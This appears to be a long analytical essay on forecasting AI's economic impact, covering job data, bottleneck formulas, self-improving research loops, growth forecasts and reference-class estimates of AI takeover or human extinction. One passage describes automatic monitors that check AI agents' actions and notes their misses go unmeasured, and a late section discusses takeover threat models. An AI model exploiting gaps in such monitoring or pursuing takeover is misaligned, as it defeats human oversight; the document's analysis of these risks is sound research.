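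Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed the rise in interest rates, which began in March 2022 and made it more expensive for firms to expand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the result barely changed. The gap also kept widening after rates began to fall. Their measure of sensitivity mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

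Exposed occupations grew unusually fast in 2020, so some decline was to be expected when the pandemic boom ended. Youth employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom and were complete by late 2022. The other 17 need a different explanation. The gap between the most and least exposed jobs also remains when technology companies, which hired heavily during the pandemic, are left out.

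*Working from home.* A beginner learns less from colleagues she never meets, so firms that work remotely may prefer experienced staff. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and the hiring of young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found the link. They think the results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls.

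Education is the most serious rival explanation. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, and graduates may have struggled in recent years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimated decline from 18% to 9%. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for education, interest rates and remote work together in one of their samples, the estimate fell to 5% and could have been zero. But if AI replaces knowledge acquired in formal education, then allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. The true figure could lie anywhere between the estimates that allow for education and those that don't, and nobody yet knows how to separate the effects of AI and education.

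The timing also casts doubt on AI as the original cause. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, and firms needed time to change their hiring, so something else must have started the decline, even if AI later deepened it.

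Reports from firms and their employees are mixed. Most businesses in the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* expected AI to change their staffing little or not at all in the next year, and many used it to produce more with their existing staff. In a Gallup poll described by Tom's Hardware, 34% of employees at firms that use AI said their employer was hiring, against 28% at other firms, but 23% said their employer was cutting jobs, against 16% at other firms. Firms that use AI may simply be changing their staffing faster in both directions.

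The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, youth employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13% behind the least exposed fifth in ADP's records, but only 2% behind in a large government survey, a gap small enough that it could be chance. The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20%. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration. During those years the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which may explain some of the difference. ADP's sample also contains mostly larger firms and follows only those that stayed in business throughout, so a young programmer whom a large company would once have hired may instead have joined a start-up outside the sample.

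## What the cases share, and where AI differs in kind

AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, but its measured effects on output and jobs are still within the range of those produced by earlier technologies. That could continue, unless some property of AI means the patterns seen in the older cases no longer hold. People who expect such a change usually name one of five properties, and some older technologies already had a few of them.

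| | Cost of another copy | Speed | Range of tasks | Human operator | Help in making its successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | Metal, labour and space | Steady power far beyond muscle | Anything a turning shaft can drive | Needed, as stoker and machine minder | Little: power for the workshop |
| Vehicles | Like engines, often plus track or roads | Several times a horse's | Moving people and goods, ploughing | Needed | Little: transport of materials |
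| Microscopes | Skilled lens-making, later factory work | No faster than the eye | Observation in many sciences | Needed to look and interpret | Little |
| Organisations | Years of hiring and training | Human | Almost anything people do | Made of people | Large but slow: members redesign them |
| Older software | Almost nothing | Billions of times human at arithmetic | Tasks with written rules, and a few narrow learned ones | Usually needed for the rest of the job | Some: chip design, compilers |
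| Current AI | Almost nothing, plus computing to run it | Often far faster than a person at reading, writing and coding | Most work with text, code and images, little physical work | Needed less often, mainly to direct and check | Large and growing, under human direction |

In all the older cases, people did whatever the technology could not do, and their work limited total output. Someone still had to mind the loom when engines improved, and to decide on the loan when computers got faster. The largest gains came only after people rearranged the rest of the work, which often took decades. People also did nearly all the thinking behind each new version, so the pace of improvement depended on how many inventors there were and how well they worked.

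*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that none of seven great changes, from writing and the printing press to nuclear weapons and the internet, was a true singularity, meaning a break after which familiar patterns and institutions stop working. Seven cases are too few to rule out an eighth that behaves differently. The paper also proposes signs of such a break, including AI systems that substantially improve their own training without human oversight. None of the seven could do anything like that, so they can't show what would happen if AI did.

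### Copying

Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as it has chips for. In November 2026, Anthropic charged $40 per million tokens of output from its new model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so a thousand-word memo costs about five cents, plus the cost of anything the model writes while working it out.

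Older software was as cheap to copy as AI models are, and long-run growth did not rise. Books have been cheap to copy for longer still. Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, compare AI to writing and printing because it multiplies what people can do with knowledge, but they note that a written page only stores thoughts, while a model can produce new ones. Somebody has to read a printed tax manual and apply it to a particular business. A model can do some of the applying, so a firm that copies it gets something closer to another accountant than another manual. This difference is real, but Fang and colleagues do not estimate its size. In their equations, AI multiplies people's capacity to think by an unspecified factor.

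If copies of an AI could do whole jobs, the amount of skilled work done would no longer depend on the number of skilled people. A country's workforce rarely grows by more than one or two per cent a year, and an accountant takes years to train. The number of AI workers would depend on chips instead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year. If each copy kept using the same amount of computing, the number of copies could more than triple every year.

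In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on research and engineering at any one time, Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. They are not equivalent to 30,000 engineers, because agents have trouble coordinating and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. A hundred second opinions from such copies may be worth little more than one.

### Speed

Fang and colleagues describe a test in which twenty experienced lawyers looked for risks in confidentiality agreements. The lawyers were 85% accurate and took 92 minutes on average. An AI system was 94% accurate and took 26 seconds, so it was about 212 times as fast.

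Speed like this meets the same bottlenecks as that of ordinary software. Suppose two companies take three weeks to agree on a contract, and their lawyers spend 92 minutes of that time looking for risks. If AI does this part in 26 seconds, the companies can sign about an hour and a half sooner.

A faster thinker can speed up a proof in which each step depends on the one before, while extra copies can't. A model that thinks quickly could therefore shorten projects that can't be shortened by hiring more people. An employer can't buy this kind of speedup from a lawyer, but Anthropic already sells some of it in a mode where Fable 5.2 produces text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

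AI could break the link between how long a project takes and how long people need to think. That link holds as long as people do any long part of the thinking, and even without them a project would still have to wait for deliveries, experiments and courts. Copying and speed therefore matter most when AI can do nearly all of a job, which depends on the other properties.

### Range of tasks and the human operator

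If machines do a share *s* of a job instantly, the bottleneck formula puts the greatest possible speed-up at

1 / (1 − *s*).

This limit is 2 when machines do half of the job, 10 when they do 90%, and 100 when they do 99%. Raising *s* from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the limit from 2 to 2.5, but an increase a tenth that size, from 0.98 to 0.99, doubles it from 50 to 100.

The gains from automation rise sharply as *s* approaches 1, but most of the economic record comes from jobs in which machines left a large part to people. Gains in those jobs were moderate, and a forecaster could reasonably extend that trend and miss the sharp rise, because the record contains almost no evidence about what happens near *s* = 1. At *s* = 1, output no longer depends on human labour, as with the engine that needed no attendant.

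Some single tasks have reached that point. Telephone exchanges connect calls without operators, and chess programs play without help from grandmasters. But a company or an economy consists of many tasks, and no earlier technology came close to doing all of them. One AI model can do many tasks without a separate program for each, so one improvement can raise *s* in many jobs at once. This combination of range and independence from human help is the best candidate for a difference in kind.

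The tests of range show fast progress on work that people do at a computer. In one of them, CORE-Bench, a system gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could do some tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, which was about as long as METR could measure.

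The effects on companies have been much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In a test, somebody has already chosen the problem and collected everything needed to solve it, but in most companies those steps are part of the job.

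Several kinds of step keep *s* below one:

- *Human steps.* Somebody has to decide what the work is for, as with the conditions for Ashby's machine. Clients may want to deal with a person, and colleagues have to agree before a plan can go ahead.
- *Physical steps.* Nurses lift patients and electricians open walls. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind model for robots sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive for a robot, but on a line that handles a thousand parts a day it would leave about forty for somebody to deal with.
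- *Legal steps.* The law often requires a licensed doctor to sign a prescription and an official to approve a building. A government can keep such a rule even after machines can do the work well.

Legal and political limits affect the supply of AI too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

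People usually automate the easiest tasks first, so the last few per cent may take longer than all the rest. Progress on the earlier tasks is also least useful for predicting progress on these. Anyone who expects *s* to reach 0.99 soon has to explain how the remaining tasks will be automated, and a rising average test score does not show this.

### Mistakes and the cost of checking

AI is less reliable than many older tools. A crane that lifts a ton one day will lift a ton the next, and an inspector can test and certify it. A language model may answer one question correctly and then get a slightly different one wrong, without any change in tone to indicate the error.

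Small error rates add up over long tasks. If a program gets each step right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% a step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. This is one reason AI's usefulness is uneven. A modest improvement in reliability can make a long task practical, but until then someone has to check for mistakes.

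Checking takes time that the limit of 1/(1 − *s*) leaves out. If the machine takes no time but a person needs a fraction *v* of the old time to check its work, *v* takes the place of 1/*k* in the bottleneck formula, and the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* × *v*).

| Share done by machine | No checking | Checking takes 1% of the old time | Checking takes 10% of the old time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
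| 99% | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 100% | No limit | 100 | 10 |

If checking took a tenth of the total time before automation, a company that automates everything else can work at most ten times faster. Faster checking would then help it more than a better model would. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic, as it did at the software company that set out to double its output.

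The effort needed to check work varies greatly between fields. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to write it in a language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody has to read the proof to know that the steps follow. Finding out whether a new school curriculum works, by contrast, may take ten years. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's safety report, quotes Anthropic's finding of "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a test with biology experts. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideus were. Noticing either fault requires knowing the field well, so checking that kind of work takes experts' time, which is expensive.

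Companies can also have programs do the checking. Anthropic uses an automatic monitor to check every action of its internal agents, and in August 2026 it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records of the agents' work each week, and people look at about 50 of the most serious, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. Automatic checking makes *v* very small, but the result is then only as reliable as the monitor. It is hard to measure what a monitor misses, because nobody has looked at those cases.

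### A technology that does research on itself

Engines drove the workshops that built more engines, and engineers have long designed computers with computers, but people did most of the research in both cases. AI could take over that part. To see what would follow, let *A* be the level of a technology, let *R* be the research effort that goes into it, and let

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β).

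The left side is the speed at which the technology improves, and *c* is a constant. The number λ describes how much extra effort achieves. If it is 1, twice the effort finds twice as much, and if it is lower, researchers partly repeat one another's work. The number β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and at 0 they don't get harder. Both numbers are 1 in the microscope formula above.

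Whenever β is above 0, human researchers can keep up steady progress only if their number keeps growing. But suppose that the technology does its own research, so that *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), and each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
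|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 42 months | 20 years |

In the top row, progress speeds up with no further help from outside. In the equation, *A* grows without limit before the end of the eighth year, though in reality something else would run short first. In the bottom row, the technology also does all its own research, but progress keeps slowing. Fully automating research is therefore not enough to cause an explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring one.

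Technical progress would no longer depend on the number of human researchers. This is true in every row of the table, but progress accelerates only in the first. The difference between the first and last rows is too small to measure reliably for AI.

### How much AI contributes to AI research

Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its programs, and that the company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code each quarter as before 2025. But the amount of code is a poor measure of research, as the small rise in finished programs on GitHub suggests.

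In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Its scale runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for AI that finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution to use without humans. At level 3 Claude does large pieces of the work under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of the work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, when more than 90% was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5.

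The rise is very fast, but the index doesn't measure the speed of research. If the 26% now took no time and nothing else had changed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The work at level 3 has presumably become faster too, by an unknown amount. Anthropic compiled the index from its own internal messages and documents, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

Researchers' own estimates of their gains are higher. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how it ran its survey or what the figure means. Programmers have misjudged even whether AI made them faster or slower, so self-reports deserve little weight without measurements to support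 them.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model as "well below" the company's human researchers and engineers, and its ability to speed up research as in line with current trends. Mowshowitz reports a higher outside estimate from early November, in which METR put the acceleration of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerns an internal model that he considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released a few days later. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for dangerous acceleration of research, but Mowshowitz argues that nobody can be confident of that given METR's estimate.

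If METR's central figure is right, Anthropic makes a year's progress in a little over six months. No engine or microscope sped up its own development as much. But this could be a one-time increase. The feedback equation is about whether the improvements lead to further improvements large enough to keep the pace rising.

### Is the loop self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added researchers or chips, which they call *self-sustaining* acceleration. They multiply three numbers, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is more than 1.

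1. *What research effort achieves.* This is λ/β in the equation above. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen to about a third each year, and research effort has roughly tripled each year, so they put the ratio at about 1.
2. *What better algorithms do for ability.* They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests in one score. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points.
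3. *What ability does for research effort.* This is the number they know least about, so they worked out how large it would have to be.

For each doubling of efficiency to lead to the next, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. At that rate, 4.5 points roughly double the effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

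For comparison, they spread the reported fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% a point. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56, and it plays the same role as Yudkowsky's *k*. An initial improvement of 1% leads to further improvements that bring the total to 1%/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%, before the effect fades out. For engines that help to make engines, the corresponding total was about 1.05%. The AI loop is therefore much stronger than the engine loop, but still too weak to sustain itself.

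The 9% could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and it applies to people's tasks, while research also needs chips for experiments. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the effect of each point is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The average could therefore be below the threshold while the latest value is close to it.

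They also describe ways the loop could speed up for a while and then stall. By one estimate, about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research in 2024 went on experiments, and only 10% on the final training of its models. Programs that propose ten times as many ideas don't help much if there are only enough chips to test a few of them. AI may also improve just one part of the process. If training consists of two procedures that use equal amounts of computing, and AI makes one a hundred times more efficient, the whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Some algorithms have worked best with much more computing, so better ones might help little until companies built more data centres.

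Two members of the team, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation very loose and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise concludes that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Participants in a METR study of August 2025 were less worried. Experts gave a median 20% chance, and forecasters with strong records 8%, that effective computing (chips and better algorithms combined) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. They made those forecasts before most of the gains described here.

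### Explosive growth and weak links

Faster progress in AI would not by itself make the whole economy grow faster. Tom Davidson argued in 2021 that AI could cause explosive growth, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023. They define explosive growth as world output rising by about 30% a year, roughly ten times its recent pace.

Their case starts from the fact that people can build more machines but not more workers. If machines and buildings earn a third of all income, doubling them raises output by only about 26%, because each worker gets less out of the extra equipment. Growth from investment alone therefore slows. If AI and robots could do all the work, doubling the machines would double the output. Part of that output would pay for more machines and part for research to improve them, so the growth rate could rise.

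A company can go through a version of this before a country does. Better models bring in revenue, which buys chips to train still better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that such loops add to the research loop, so the total could pass 1 even if the research loop stayed at 0.56. They have not estimated how much the extra loops contribute. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the outcome as a contest between diminishing returns and self-improvement.

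Economists who doubt that AI will bring runaway growth point to the tasks it would leave undone. Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links because they limit what the whole economy can produce. Even if software and legal advice were almost free, people would still need houses, meals and care for the old, and they would spend a growing share of their income on whatever machines had not made cheap. In 2021 William Nordhaus, who had measured the falling price of computing, looked for signs that information technology was starting to replace other inputs on the scale that runaway growth requires. He concluded that such growth was not near, but his data end before ChatGPT and so don't cover newer models.

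Weak links limit how far output can rise, but not necessarily how fast. Suppose machines come to do 99% of all work and people are essential for the rest. If everyone moves to the remaining 1%, output can become at most a hundred times as large. If output grew 30% a year, it would reach that limit in less than 18 years, and growth would then slow. If it took a century, growth would average only about 4.7% a year. If people remain essential for 10% of the work, output can rise only tenfold, which would take less than nine years at 30% a year. Both camps can therefore accept the bottleneck formula; they disagree about how much work will resist automation, and for how long.

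The formula also assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining jobs. If redundant accountants cannot become nurses, care stays scarce for longer and output rises less.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Progress could become very fast in mathematics, programming and other work that is easy to check, but stay slow in work that depends on messy facts and other people. The feedback loop requires only ability in the easily checked work, so AI could improve its own algorithms at a growing pace for some time while output per hour in hospitals, schools and building firms hardly changed.

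## How the estimate changes with the reference class chosen

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. At one end, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, projects growth of 10 to 20% a year, while at the other, Acemoglu expects AI to add about half a per cent in total over a decade (Princeton, 2026, summarising the economist Nick Bloom's research). Much of the gap comes from which past cases forecasters extrapolate from and what they count within them.

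### Past waves and sums of tasks

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) forecasts the effect of AI in two ways, the first based on earlier waves of technology. Output per hour in Europe grew by 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1% from 1921 to 1932, when factories were switching to electricity. In the United States it grew by 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2% from 1996 to 2007, as information technology spread. If AI has an effect of the same size, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Bunel expect this gain, like the earlier ones, to end once the whole economy has adopted the technology.

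This method attributes the whole acceleration to the technology, but Europe was also recovering from the First World War in the 1920s. Aghion and Bunel leave out 1914 to 1920, which doesn't remove the later recovery. The result also depends on which wave is chosen. Crafts's figures for steam would give 0.41 of a percentage point a year for 1850–70 and 0.02 for 1800–30.

The predicted date of the productivity gains depends just as much on the starting point chosen. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, and Aghion and Bunel conclude that AI should do so within a few years. That makes sense if the thirty years began when machine learning became prominent in the 1990s, but counting from the release of ChatGPT would put the gains in the 2050s.

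Their forecast for the waves starts in 2024, so a first check is possible. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on American productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Bontadini and colleagues read the figures more favourably, but they count all software, not only AI.

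Aghion and Bunel's other method is the cost-share rule, which they took from Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. The forecaster multiplies four numbers to get the rise in total factor productivity over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the numbers that each side used:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
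| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved on each | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

No input differs by more than a factor of three between the two forecasts, but together the differences make one forecast about ten times the other. Acemoglu forecasts about 0.06 of a percentage point a year, and Aghion and Bunel forecast 0.68. When Aghion and Bunel used the lowest and highest values they found in the research, their forecast ranged from 0.07 to 1.24.

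Each input to the task method rests on a reference class, even though the method looks like the inside view because it starts from what AI does instead of from history. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which stands in for all AI. His 27% is the average of two studies, which stand in for every task that AI could affect. Aghion and Bunel added an experiment in which programmers gained 56%, and so reached 40% instead of 27%. They took their 60% from a study of the abilities that jobs require, while Acemoglu took his 20% from a study of individual tasks.

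Aghion and Bunel clearly have the better argument on one of these inputs. Keeping the 23% fixed for ten years assumes that AI will not get cheaper. If the cost of computing falls by 22% a year, as it had been doing, the same computer-vision study implies that about half of the tasks will be profitable to automate within a decade, or about 80% if the cost falls by 50% a year.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn. He supposes that at most 73% of the affected tasks are of this kind and that AI saves a quarter as much on the rest. The gain is then 0.66% × (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25), or about 0.53%. He leaves out AI's effects on science because he doesn't expect large ones within ten years. Anyone who thinks AI is already helping science as the microscope did will therefore reject his total, even if they accept all four of his numbers.

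The two methods' estimates are closer than they look, because they use different measures of productivity. Estimates from the waves use output per hour, which also rises when firms buy more equipment, while the task method uses total factor productivity. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD working paper, estimates gains of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year in total factor productivity and 0.4 to 0.9 in output per hour, which is about 1.5 times as much. At that ratio, Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 becomes roughly 1 point, well inside the range from the waves. But their range of inputs would have allowed any result from about 0.1 to 1.9 points after the same conversion, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

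### The estimates of 2026

The forecasts have not converged after two more years of evidence. In June 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported Acemoglu's estimate as roughly 0.55% over the next decade, almost the same as before. In December, according to EconoTimes' *ECB's Vujčić says AI could lift euro area productivity growth*, the central banker Boris Vujčić cited European Central Bank staff estimates that AI could add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to euro area productivity growth, or about half that if firms adopt it slowly.

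Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points a year from records of what people do with Claude. *AI Economics* (2026) points out that this calculation has the same theoretical basis as Acemoglu's and attributes the gap to a disagreement about what AI does when people use it. The records have their own bias, since people turn to Claude for the tasks where it helps them most.

Acharya and colleagues avoided assumptions about tasks by starting from companies. The gains of adopters and the small losses of other companies imply a rise of 0.61% in total productivity. This is very close to Acemoglu's figure, but probably by coincidence, because they studied the years before ChatGPT and he was forecasting the decade after it.

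In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's own institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe three scenarios up to 2030 rather than choosing between the inputs. The MIT Stone Center converts these into extra productivity growth of 0.12 percentage points a year in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the substantial one and 2.10 in the extreme one. Total output can grow much faster, because it also depends on investment and because AI's effect builds up over the period. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and output is then growing by 15% a year. Jones is the economist who warned about weak links, so the same person can take both bottlenecks and explosive growth seriously.

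### Farming, industry and a third jump

Even the extreme scenario is slow compared with a forecast based on the longest history. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, written in the late 1990s, Robin Hanson fitted a few periods of steady growth to two million years of estimated world output. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 909 years once they farmed, and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth became about 246 times faster with farming and another 144 times faster with industry. If AI belongs in the same class as farming and industry, and the next jump is of similar size, the world economy will double every nine to sixteen days.

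Hanson said that the pattern only weakly suggested such a jump. The pattern rests on two changes, and nobody measured output in the Stone Age. The exercise does show that growth rates have changed enormously before, so a forecaster can't rule out another change just because growth has been steady for a century. That century lies inside one of Hanson's periods, and the record within a period doesn't indicate when that period will end.

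In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that standard theory allows explosive growth, but they regard growth above 10% as extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They argue that explosive growth requires automation to be fast and reach the whole economy, and people to keep spending heavily on what machines make instead of on things that still need human work. Firms must also invest and find buyers, and AI must speed up research and not cause ruinous cyberattacks.

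They also recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in fifteen years is forecasting growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make them ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. A forecaster who would hesitate to predict that hundredfold rise should also hesitate to predict 16.6% growth.

Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI companies extrapolate from their immediate surroundings, which would mean using programming as the reference class for all work. Programming is a poor choice because it is easy to check and needs no physical steps.

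### A forecast from failure alone

Reference classes can also be used to estimate when general AI will arrive. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how likely someone should think general AI is if they knew only that people had been trying to build it since 1956. By general AI he meant programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He called such estimates *semi-informative priors*, because they use some information about the problem but not how close researchers seem to be.

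Suppose that the chance of success in the first year was 1 in *m*. Each year of failure is a little evidence that the problem is hard, so after *n* failures the chance for the next year falls to 1/(*m* + *n*). The chance of success within the next *y* years works out as

*y* / (*m* + *n* + *y* − 1).

To choose *m*, Davidson looked at several classes, including technologies that a serious research field was trying to build, inventions that transformed society, and notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 a year. He chose a first-year chance of success between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300. After 64 years without success, up to the end of 2020, this gave a 1.5% to 9% chance of general AI by 2036, with a central estimate of 4%. He also tried counting researchers' effort and computing power instead of years. Since both had been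 growing fast, this raised his central estimate to 8%.

Applying the yearly formula again at the end of 2026 lowers the middle estimate for 2036 from 4% to 2.6%. During those six years AI went from writing clumsy paragraphs to proving theorems, but the formula's only input from that period is that general AI has not arrived. Davidson offered his figures as a starting point for people to adjust using other evidence, and that adjustment now matters far more than the starting point.

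### One class, many answers

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses reference classes to estimate how likely AI much more capable than people is to wipe them out or take over what they control. One of these classes is the arrival of a newly capable species, chiefly humans. His estimates of the share of available resources such a species controls within fifty years range from 50% to less than one in ten billion.

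Freitas-Groff's answers differ because he counted different things. People already use about half of all land, and if the trend continued they would one day use all of it. People and their domestic animals make up 4% of the weight of all animals, but only 0.016% of the weight of all living things, most of which are plants. He also asked whether humans are typical. There are eight species of great ape and about 450 species of primate, and only one took over the planet. When he counted every primate species as a case, he divided the human share by 450. He also halved the results for the fifty-year period, because he thought AI was equally likely to move at computer speed or at the much slower pace of a biological species.

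The lowest estimate seems to contain an error. Dividing 0.016% by 450 and halving the result gives about one in six million, but Freitas-Groff's figure is more than two thousand times smaller. It is exactly what one gets by dividing by the numbers of primate species, primate genera, ape species and ape genera in turn, although he presents these as alternatives. Even with this corrected, the estimates differ by a factor of almost three million.

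The result also depends on how the estimates are averaged. The ordinary average of his estimates for this class is 6%, but their geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is 0.014%, about 400 times smaller. If one method gives 50% and another gives one in a million, the ordinary average is 25% and the geometric mean, taken on the odds, is 0.1%. The ordinary average depends almost entirely on the largest estimates, while a single tiny estimate, even a mistaken one, can make the geometric mean far smaller.

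Across all his reference classes, Freitas-Groff puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He calls the exercise rough and weights the classes by judgement. His estimate from past inventions also depends mostly on the probability he assumes at the start. Because people have never gone extinct, he has to assume a probability and lower it for each invention that didn't cause extinction. With his starting assumption, 81 such inventions would leave a 0.6% chance that the next one does.

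### Hanson and Yudkowsky on method

If one reference class can give answers that differ by a factor of millions, people need a rule for choosing an answer. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how to choose in 2008, in the same exchange as their dispute over UberTool, the imaginary company that outgrows the rest of the economy.

Hanson argued that every forecast leaves out most of the details and keeps a few, so forecasters must decide which simplifications to trust. He didn't defend analogies as such, but trusted simplifications that people had already tested on cases with known outcomes, such as economists' findings about how innovations spread. He thought that anyone who invents a new concept for the distant future should first show that it explains something about the past.

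Yudkowsky replied that a reference class based on surface likeness is not evidence, however many members it has. Enthusiasts once expected neural networks to think because, like brains, they consisted of many simple units working in parallel. This was no reason to expect intelligence unless the likeness included whatever makes brains intelligent. He thought the outside view, which predicts from how similar cases turned out, works for things like student theses, where the same causes of delay operate every time, but not for an invention that works through new causes. In his view, arguments about such an invention end in "reference class tennis", with each side insisting on its own class.

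Neural networks did later become the basis of capable AI, so the enthusiasts' conclusion was better than their argument, which relied on a likeness to the brain that the failed networks also had. Freitas-Groff's data illustrate Yudkowsky's point more neatly. When people bring a predatory mammal to an island, the chance that a given bird species dies out rises by about 0.6 of a percentage point, but it doesn't rise when the mammal eats plants. The forecast therefore depends on whether the mammal eats birds, even though "new mammals on islands" is a natural class.

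Freitas-Groff thinks the complaint about tennis is informative but doesn't rule out using reference classes. Some classes are more plausible than others, and listing them at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his own list, the more weight someone gives to what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be.

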